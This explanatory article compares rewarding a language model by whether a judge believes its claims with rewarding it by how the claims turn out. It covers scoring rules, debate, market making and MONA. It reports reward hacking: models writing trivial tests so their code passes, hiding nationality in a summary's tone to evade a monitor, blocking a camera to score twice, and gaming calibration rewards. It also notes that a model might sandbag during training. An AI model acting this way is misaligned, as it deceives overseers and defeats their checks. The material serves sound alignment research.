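# Rewarding AI claims by how they turn out or by whether a judge believes them

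## Two ways of rewarding an AI's claims

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and much of that text makes claims, such as that a sum comes to 77, that two medicines are safe to take together, or that a party will win the next election. Developers first train the model to continue vast amounts of existing text. They then train it further on scores for its own answers, so they need a way to decide how good a claim is. They can reward the model when a judge, human or machine, believes or approves the claim. Or they can check whether the claim is true and reward the model if it is, which may mean waiting until the outcome is known. The two methods often favour the same answer, but they differ when a claim is more convincing than it is likely to be true, or when a true claim fails to convince the judge.

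### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, actions that lead to reward become more frequent. The thermostat learns to run the heater when the room is cold and stop it when the room is warm, although the designer supplies only the reward and never writes down that rule.

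For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature and the whole answer takes the place of the switch. The model writes several answers to one prompt, each answer receives a score, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how probable each next word is. In a simple form, the rule is:

change in parameters ∝ (score of the answer − average score) × (direction that makes the answer more probable)

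Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. A widely used version of this method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), averages the scores of answers to the same prompt and divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of the scores.

This rule depends on truth only through the score, which can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting such errors instead of doing the task better. For example, some language models used as judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Reward hacking requires no intention to cheat, because the rule makes empty answers more common if they happen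 to score well.

### Where the score comes from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the oldest of the common arrangements. Developers start with a model that already answers questions. They show human raters pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each rater prefers. They use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single number. Then they train the language model by reinforcement learning, with that number as its score. OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, which later versions built on, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert.

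The reward model usually rests on a formula that links scores to choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A lead of one point therefore corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these probabilities. The score summarizes what raters tend to choose, and raters weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness along with accuracy, so it is not an estimate of the probability that an answer is true. Because the reward model at best approximates what developers want, they usually subtract a penalty when the language model moves far from its starting point.

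Another language model can replace the raters. Developers give it two answers and written instructions, such as to favour accuracy and ignore length, and ask which answer is better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way, using a list of written principles that includes truthfulness. Other developers give the model a rubric, a checklist for one particular prompt. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a machine comparison less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while machine ratings are consistent but biased. Bias may be the worse problem here, since Gupta and Joshi find that random scoring errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger sometimes make training collapse.

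Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. Lambert and his co-authors coined the name in 2024 for Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the method popular soon afterwards. Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs what the model wrote on inputs whose correct outputs are known.

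### What settles the score

Here, a judge is a person or model whose assessment of a claim becomes a training reward. A judge-belief reward is higher the more the judge accepts or approves of the claim. An outcome reward depends on the result of checking the claim against something other than the judge's opinion, such as an answer key, a test run or an election result.

Humans and machines can each give either kind of reward. A teacher who marks sums against an answer key gives an outcome reward. A reward model gives a judge-belief reward even if no human reads the answers during reinforcement learning, because its score is based only on what raters liked. A language model helps to give an outcome reward if it compares a response with a reference answer, but it gives a judge-belief reward if it forms a view from the response alone.

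In practice, checking answers also involves some opinion. A string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi report, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives (correct answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted), while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. An answer key therefore sets the standard outside the judge, but a person or program still has to apply it. The key may also differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer as far as experimenters know it.

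In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. An outcome reward aims at truthfulness. A judge-belief reward depends on what a third party comes to believe, so it aims directly at neither truthfulness nor honesty, and it favours truth only as far as that party can recognize it. Evans and colleagues list training on human assessments of truth as a way to make systems more truthful, but they expect direct assessment to become harder as systems improve. They compare the extreme case to asking a hunter-gatherer whether birds evolved from dinosaurs. They also warn that any mechanism for deciding what is true will make errors, which applies to answer keys too.

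### Scoring a stated probability

When a claim is uncertain, a model can give a probability instead of a yes or no. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often its claims are correct, so that about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence come true. To measure calibration, researchers group claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct claims in each bin, and average the gaps to get the expected calibration error. A forecaster can have a low error and still be uninformative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

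Scoring rules grade each claim separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A claim given a probability of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it proves true and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it does not. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and higher scores are better. The same claim scores −0.36 if it proves true and −1.20 if it does not. The Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score falls without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

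The plain RLVR reward of 1 or 0 gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a reward that subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, had an expected calibration error of 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the Brier term. Accuracy was similar, at 63.0% and 62.1%. Both are outcome rewards, so someone who knows only that developers reward a model by outcomes can infer little about its calibration without knowing the formula.

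### One claim under four rewards

Suppose a claim is 60% likely to be true on the available evidence, which the judge cannot check. In answer A, the model says it is 95% sure of the claim and explains it confidently, and the judge becomes 90% sure. In answer B, the model says it is 60% sure, and the judge becomes 60% sure.

| Reward | Answer A (95%) | Answer B (60%) | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
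| Judge's belief (higher is better) | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Expected Brier score (lower is better) | 0.3625 | 0.24 | B |
| Expected log score (higher is better) | −1.23 | −0.67 | B |
| Expected right-or-wrong reward (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |

The Brier figures weight the two possible outcomes by their probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625 for A and 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for B. The judge-belief rewards for the two answers average 0.75, with A 0.15 above the average and B 0.15 below, so the update makes answers like A more common. A reward based on the Brier score makes answers like B more common. The right-or-wrong reward is the same for both answers because they assert the same claim.

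B scores better than A only on average. The claim proves true six times in ten, and then A has the better Brier score, 0.0025 against B's 0.16. When the claim proves false, A scores 0.9025 against B's 0.36, and this gap is large enough to give B the better average. The result of a single claim may therefore reward the overconfident answer, and it takes many claims to show B's advantage reliably.

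The example also assumes a credulous judge. A judge who knew that the evidence supported only 60% and marked down answers that overstated it would prefer B. Much of the argument for judge-belief rewards depends on whether developers can produce such judges.

### Claims checkable now, later or perhaps never

Some claims can be checked immediately, such as the answer to a sum or whether a program passes its tests. An outcome reward is easy to compute for these claims, but it covers only what the check examines. For example, a response that reaches the correct sum through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

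Other claims can be checked only later. Nobody can grade a model's forecast of an election until the election is over. A resolver, which may be a person, a model, a program or a vote, then declares the claim true or false, a step called resolution. The resolver applies resolution criteria, which are written rules that specify what counts as the claim being true, by when and according to which source.

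Developers can avoid most of the wait by training on events that have already happened and hiding the result. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, gave a model only information from before each event, asked for a probability, and rewarded it using proper scoring rules on the known outcome. The model's Brier score improved by 27% over its starting point. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Their model searched the web for itself, and filters removed anything published after each question's cutoff date. The method depends on those filters, because a single later article can reveal the result. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a slower alternative, in which the training system stores a model's forecasts of future events and updates the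 model only after the outcomes are known and the rewards filled in. This avoids leakage, but it rules out questions about the distant future because the model can't be rewarded until the event happens.

Some claims may be impossible for anyone to check, such as claims about whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has died, or whether a perfect copy of a person would be the same person. Matters of taste raise a similar difficulty. Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different models, is better, and contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer. A judge can give an opinion on the poems or the promise, so a judge-belief reward is possible. An outcome reward is not, and its supporters have to hope that what a model learns from settled questions carries over to these ones.

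Some people would keep the judge but try to make it harder to fool, for example through debate, in which a second model attacks the claim before the judge decides. Others would reward claims by how they turn out wherever possible, and a third group would train models towards truth with neither reward. These groups disagree about how much training misleads judges and whether a model learns anything about unsettled questions from settled ones. They also disagree about how well people can write and apply resolution criteria, and whether rewarding correct forecasts gives a model a reason to cause the events it forecasts.

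## The case for rewarding what a judge comes to believe

Much of the work that people want from capable AI systems has no known correct answer to check against. Examples include deciding whether a company should interview a certain applicant, whether a large change to a program is safe to adopt, and which experiment a laboratory should run next. Waiting for results often doesn't help, because a company that rejects an applicant never learns how she would have done in the job, and a program can run well for a year with a serious flaw in it. Even when results do come in, someone has to decide whether they are good. People who favour judge-belief rewards conclude that the reward for this kind of work has to come from judgement, and that researchers should try to improve that judgement.

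*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how supervision gets harder as tasks do. For the easiest tasks, a person can show the model what to do. For harder ones, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person can't demonstrate the task but can recognize success. For still harder tasks, the result may contain a subtle flaw that the person would notice only if someone pointed it out. The criticism may also be mistaken, and then someone has to point out the mistake. Irving and colleagues proposed that AI systems should supply these criticisms. A judge who can't assess an answer alone may be able to do so after hearing a capable opponent argue against it.

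They also gave a reason to accept some loss of performance. A model trained without such a method might give better answers that nobody can explain, but people would have less reason to trust those answers, and acting on them might be dangerous.

### How a debate runs

In the simplest version, two models receive the same question and each states an answer. Neither is assigned a side, so they may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and reinforcement learning trains each model to win. Because human judges are expensive, a reward model that predicts the judge's verdict can decide most of the debates. After training, developers can ask the model a question and take its opening answer.

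Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two models, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about passports at the start, because each model had a reason to raise whatever would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line of objection and reply instead of listing every consideration.

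The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend every part of a false account, while the opponent needs to expose only one. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both models. The opponent would also earn a reward for exposing a model that claims to be 95% sure when the evidence supports only 60%. Irving and colleagues say experiments have to test the claim for each kind of question and judge.

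The reward in the basic game depends only on who wins, so a model's expected reward rises with the chance that the judge will side with it. This gives a model that is likely to lose an incentive to gamble on a misleading argument, because a heavy defeat is penalized no more than a narrow one. The judge could instead give one model a score between −1 and 1 and the other model the opposite score. This would discourage gambles that lower a model's average score, but it would make the judge's task harder.

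*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method might apply to software. One model writes a large change to a program and a second model reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which calls a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the installed version doesn't match the documentation. A human judge can check the version number quickly without reading the rest of the code.

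### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a result from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they need. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that answers yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The range of questions that H can settle depends on the help it gets:

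| Help for the judge | The answer is yes if | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) says yes | P |
| One model supplies an argument x | some x makes H(q, x) say yes | NP |
| An opponent replies with y | some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes for every y | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating turns | the same pattern continues | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for an exponential number of steps. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer.

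Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must split her total between the two halves of the range, and she says there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second figure. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob disputes the two. She says there is one in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last figure, so Alice has to name the prime, and she picks 15. The judge only has to add small numbers and check that 15 is 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a million takes about twenty rounds.

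*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the fewest bits of a debate that a judge must read to decide correctly. For questions in a class closely related to PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a roughly constant number of bits. If people can judge such debates, they could supervise a great deal of computation with a small amount of attention.

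Both results assume perfect debaters. Bob must always find the false half of Alice's count, and in a harder problem that may take more computation than any real system can do. The theorem also models the judge as a program, not a person. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments analogies, and they worry that a judge who already believes a falsehood may not accept any argument against it. They also worry that if both models learn to be honest during training, the models may lose the ability to expose lies, which would make lying a winning strategy again.

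The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Two programs, the debaters, saw an image, and one named the correct digit while the other named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else. With six random pixels, the judge recognized 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them, which made lying harder than in ordinary language.

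In 2024, Khan, Kenton and Arnesen, each with colleagues, published early studies of how accurately judges decide debates between language models. The judges in this line of work were usually language models too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in it, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that most of the early experiments used simple debates and a single dataset, QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained models through debate, and other researchers have trained judges on questions with known answers.

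### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. Under a rule called cross-examination, the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so a model that shifts its meaning risks contradicting itself.

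Rewarding victory also let debaters win by overstating probabilities. If a claim deserves a probability of 98% and a dishonest debater gives it 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be right, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a proper scoring rule and trained for the highest expected score instead of the most wins.

None of these changes stopped what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the false step. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime but whose factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would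 have to learn where the factors lie, which is a very hard problem. The honest debater can cite a test showing that the number isn't prime, but the dishonest one can reply that some unknown step in the proof behind the test must be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. A dishonest debater can defend a false answer by choosing a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has built up enough plausible false assumptions to support the answer. As far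 as they could tell, Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they studied.

The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step is sound. If one step in a thousand is false, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it by checking ten at random. An honest argument may be just as long, and a single error could ruin it too, so the judge can't reject arguments for length alone. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. This loses much of the benefit expected from the PSPACE result.

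The problem affects expert knowledge in particular. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of something, but the expert may be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems. A short computation by a model can expand into more human-checkable steps than the model can produce, which is why debaters need to explore only part of the argument.

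### Replies to obfuscation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. The drawback, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is that debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For example, a model that writes code would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

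Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to keep the shorter debates by giving the two models different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each one. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. Alice now has to find a flaw in Bob's probabilities, whereas the earlier rules required Bob to find the flaw in her argument. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins. If Alice offers an obfuscated argument, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she won't be able to show that any of them is unreasonable. The proof shows that Bob can do this on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's.

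Bob can also use low probabilities against a correct argument, so the method works only if Alice can find a stable one. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. Its probability is about 90% if each subclaim has a probability of 99.9%, but only 37% if each has a probability of 99%. A person can hardly tell 99% from 99.9%, so an argument of this form is unstable. Alice would do better to offer several separate tests of her code, so that her case still holds if one test is in doubt.

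When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on very precise judgements about many uncertain points. The restriction is still serious, because nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. In the July 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error. It came from defining stability by the probability of each subclaim given others, and the corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

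UK AISI used prover-estimator debate in a sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in the sketch does AI research in an isolated data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back a paper. To show that it is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
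- At that level of play, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
- The error rate stays that low during use, because debate and retraining continue.
- The system can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Each claim has gaps. A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them, and UK AISI knows of no reliable way to rule this out. Human judges must not make systematic errors, because training can average out random mistakes but will reward a model for exploiting a bias. Researchers can measure such errors in mathematics, where they know the answers, but people may make different errors in other subjects. The fourth claim holds only where a few errors can do little damage. UK AISI concludes that nobody can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques, although it expects better techniques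 to help.

The sketch also leaves out questions involving value judgements. This makes the safety case easier to defend, but these questions are among those that most need a judge. So even if the sketch succeeded, it would support rewarding what a judge believes for only part of the work that supporters of this approach have in mind.

### Paying for changes of mind

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), Evan Hubinger proposed another way to improve on a judge's first impression. One model, the predictor, estimates what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, earns a reward for arguments that change the estimate in either direction. The two continue until the estimate stops changing. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a final opinion, and training rewards the predictor for forecasting that opinion accurately.

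Suppose the question is whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry, and the predictor starts at 50%. The adversary mentions that the bridge passed a load test, which raises the estimate to 80% and earns the adversary 30 points. It then reveals that a main beam has cracked since the test. The estimate falls to 30%, and the adversary earns another 50 points. It can find nothing else that would change the estimate. The person reads both arguments and settles on 30%, so training moves the predictor's opening estimate for similar questions towards 30%. Developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor alone.

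The name comes from an analogy with betting markets. A trader who can affect an event makes money whenever the price doesn't yet reflect what the trader is about to do. If the price is stable, no action open to the trader would change it much. In Hubinger's scheme, arguments replace those actions, so a stable estimate should already allow for every argument the adversary could make. The predictor aims at the person's final belief because what someone believes after hearing every argument should be closer to what they would think on full reflection than a first impression, which depends on who spoke first.

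The predictor gains nothing by persuading anybody, so it has no incentive to sound more confident than the evidence allows. The adversary gains by persuasion, but it also gains by undoing the effect of its own misleading arguments. For this to work, each model must optimize only its reward for the current step. Otherwise the adversary could release information in small pieces to collect more rewards. Hubinger also suggests that the adversary should be able to question earlier copies of itself, as in cross-examination, to expose their lies.

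A stable belief can still be false. If people find a vivid anecdote more convincing than the statistics that refute it, even after hearing both, the predictor would learn to forecast the belief they form from the anecdote, and no further argument would change that forecast. Hubinger accepts that false arguments may be more convincing than true ones at convergence, and hopes that cross-examination will help. Cross-examination can reveal that a model has lied, but it doesn't help much if the person hears the correct explanation and still rejects it.

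A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a further difficulty. A debate judge only has to say which of two arguments is better, but in market making the person has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. Suppose the task is to add up a long list of numbers, and each argument may mention only two of them. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to one small sum in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. In market making, the person may have to see every number. The adversary could instead cite the predictor's own totals for each half of the list, but the person would then have to trust totals that nobody has checked.

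Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a version of market making with language models that they prompted but didn't train. The same model played both roles, and no person gave a final opinion. The predictor made up to ten estimates, stopping early if the last three lay within 0.2 of one another. Between the first estimate and the last, average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose by 6.1 points for Qwen models, 5.0 for Llama and 2.7 for GPT. On questions about justice, it rose by 10.0 points for Qwen but fell by about one point for each of the other families.

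These gains show that another round of argument often helps a model correct itself. They are weak evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because no model learned to predict a person's considered belief. Comparing a model's first and last answers also can't separate the effect of the adversary's arguments from the benefit of letting the model think again.

### Approving a plan before seeing how it turns out

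Debate and market making are meant to improve the judgement of a single answer. An AI system that writes software or runs a business takes many actions in a row, and developers could reward it for the final result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue in *MONA* (2025) that in such cases a judge's forecast of whether an action will help can be a safer reward than what happens afterwards.

Their concern is multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gains a high reward through several actions that only work together. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits early actions with the rewards that follow from them. It can discover a brilliant plan in this way, or a harmful one that nobody understands well enough to detect. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each action receives credit for:

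Ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of this action

The overseer, a person or model that acts as the judge, estimates how useful an action will be. Training rewards the action based on that estimate, and no later reward is credited to it. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer, because it gets no reward for later benefits that the overseer doesn't understand.

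Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for valid tests, then another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the task. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. With MONA, the model wrote better code, though its measured reward was lower. It no longer gained anything by writing easy tests, because the reward for passing them didn't count towards the step of writing them.

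The second setting involved loan applications. A model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, which the monitor did not detect. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but described the same figures with suspicion if the applicant was English. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality.

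The third was a simple grid game in which a program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected this. With a long enough planning horizon, the program learned to obstruct the camera with one block and score twice, while the MONA version pushed in a single block as intended.

The first two experiments support different objections to outcome rewards. In the programming task, the measure of success was poor because the model wrote the tests itself, so a better measure might have solved the problem. In the loan task, the model did make more correct decisions, but the researchers objected to how it made them, and a more accurate outcome reward would not have prevented that.

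MONA sacrifices some performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts but proved to be brilliant. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have discouraged it, so a MONA system would have been unlikely to learn it. Almost by definition, MONA earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training does. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, because developers can usually detect and correct their reward hacking. They intend it for much more capable systems, whose reward hacking developers may no longer be able to catch reliably.

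MONA also does not protect the overseer from deception within a single step. A model can still flatter a user or make a bad action sound useful, because the overseer's approval is part of its reward. Developers must therefore divide the work into steps small enough to judge well, and they may need debate or another method to help judge each step.

Approval must also not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to approve or reject the summary. The trained model soon learned again to reveal nationality through the tone of its summaries. Relying on better forecasters could cause a similar problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without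 mentioning that the method was forbidden. The overseer would then approve the summary and reward the behaviour that MONA was meant to prevent.

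## The case for rewarding how claims turn out

Debate, market making and MONA are all ways to improve a judgment made before anyone knows the answer. Supporters of outcome rewards would wait for the answer. Suppose a model forecasts in June that a central bank has a 70% chance of cutting interest rates by September. A judge in June can examine the model's reasoning, but has little evidence the model didn't have and may make the same mistakes. In October, anyone can look up what the bank did. How persuasive the model was in June doesn't affect that record, unless its forecast influenced the bank.

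*Future-as-Label*, in which Turtel and colleagues trained a model on past events, describes this as an information gap. The model sees only what was public at the time of the forecast, while the resolver sees what came out later. A language model that judges the forecast immediately can reason about the June evidence better or worse than the forecaster did, but it has no new evidence to add. In the paper's set-up, the resolver never sees the forecast or the reasoning behind it, so the model can't increase its reward by sounding sure of itself. The resolver still makes mistakes, and if it regularly missed one kind of event, the model would learn to underestimate how likely such events are. But the resolver's mistakes don't become more frequent as the model becomes more persuasive.

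The feedback is also cheap, because events determine the answers without paid annotators. *FutureWorld* finds about 2,000 possible questions a day on 72 websites and uses programs to look up the results.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Outcomes reward honesty only if the scoring formula is right. Suppose a model believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. The event happens with probability p, which gives a Brier score of (1 − q)², and otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

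p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's report affects only the first term on the right. That term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets its best (lowest) expected score by reporting what it believes. Exaggerating raises the expected score by the square of the difference between the report and the belief. Reporting 95% for a 60% belief adds 0.35², or 0.1225, which is the difference between the Brier scores of answers A and B in the earlier example.

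The log score leads to the same result by a different route. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is positive when q is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when q is above p, so the expected score is highest when the report is honest.

Many sensible-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose developers gave a model a reward of q when the event happened and 1 − q when it didn't. The expected reward would be (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, which rises with q whenever p is above one half. A model that was 60% sure would therefore get the highest expected reward by claiming to be certain.

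The second term in the Brier formula, p(1 − p), is the loss an honest forecaster still expects because of uncertainty. It is 0.25 for a belief of 50% and 0.09 for a belief of 90%. A model can reduce this loss only by finding evidence that separates events that will happen from those that won't, because claiming more confidence than it has would increase the first term. The score therefore rewards a model both for learning more and for reporting its beliefs honestly.

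### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model maximizes its reward by always guessing.

One remedy is to score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two versions of the reward. In the first, a wrong answer and an abstention both score −1, so if the model produces one of each for the same question, training does not push it towards either. In the second, a wrong answer still scores −1 but an abstention scores 0. The same pair now averages −0.5, and training pushes the model towards abstaining because the abstention scores half a point above the average and the wrong answer half a point below. Abstentions soon fell almost to zero under the first version but persisted under the second.

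If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model does better to abstain whenever it is less than 50% sure. This teaches the model whether its confidence is above 50%, but not by how much, so it would answer the same way at 51% and at 99%. Damani and colleagues tested a similar reward, with half credit for abstaining, on HotpotQA and found a calibration error of 0.31, only slightly better than the plain reward's 0.37. They also warn that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may never learn to answer them.

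Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), is the one that subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence, q, from the plain reward. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best by setting q equal to p, which earns it p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy for calibration.

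This result depends on both parts of the reward. With the Brier part alone, a model can give an absurd answer, state a confidence of zero, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues observed this in a model that had answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero after they continued training it on the Brier part alone.

Replacing the Brier part with the log score reopens the loophole, because the log penalty can outweigh the single point for a correct answer. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence then scores higher than an honest attempt unless the model is at least 65% sure. Damani and colleagues tested this on a small task in which a model was shown up to five draws from a source that produced five numbers with unknown frequencies, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never correct. The model trained with the log score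 learned to answer −1 almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The log score doesn't always cause this collapse, however, and on HotpotQA the model trained with it reached 59.5% accuracy.

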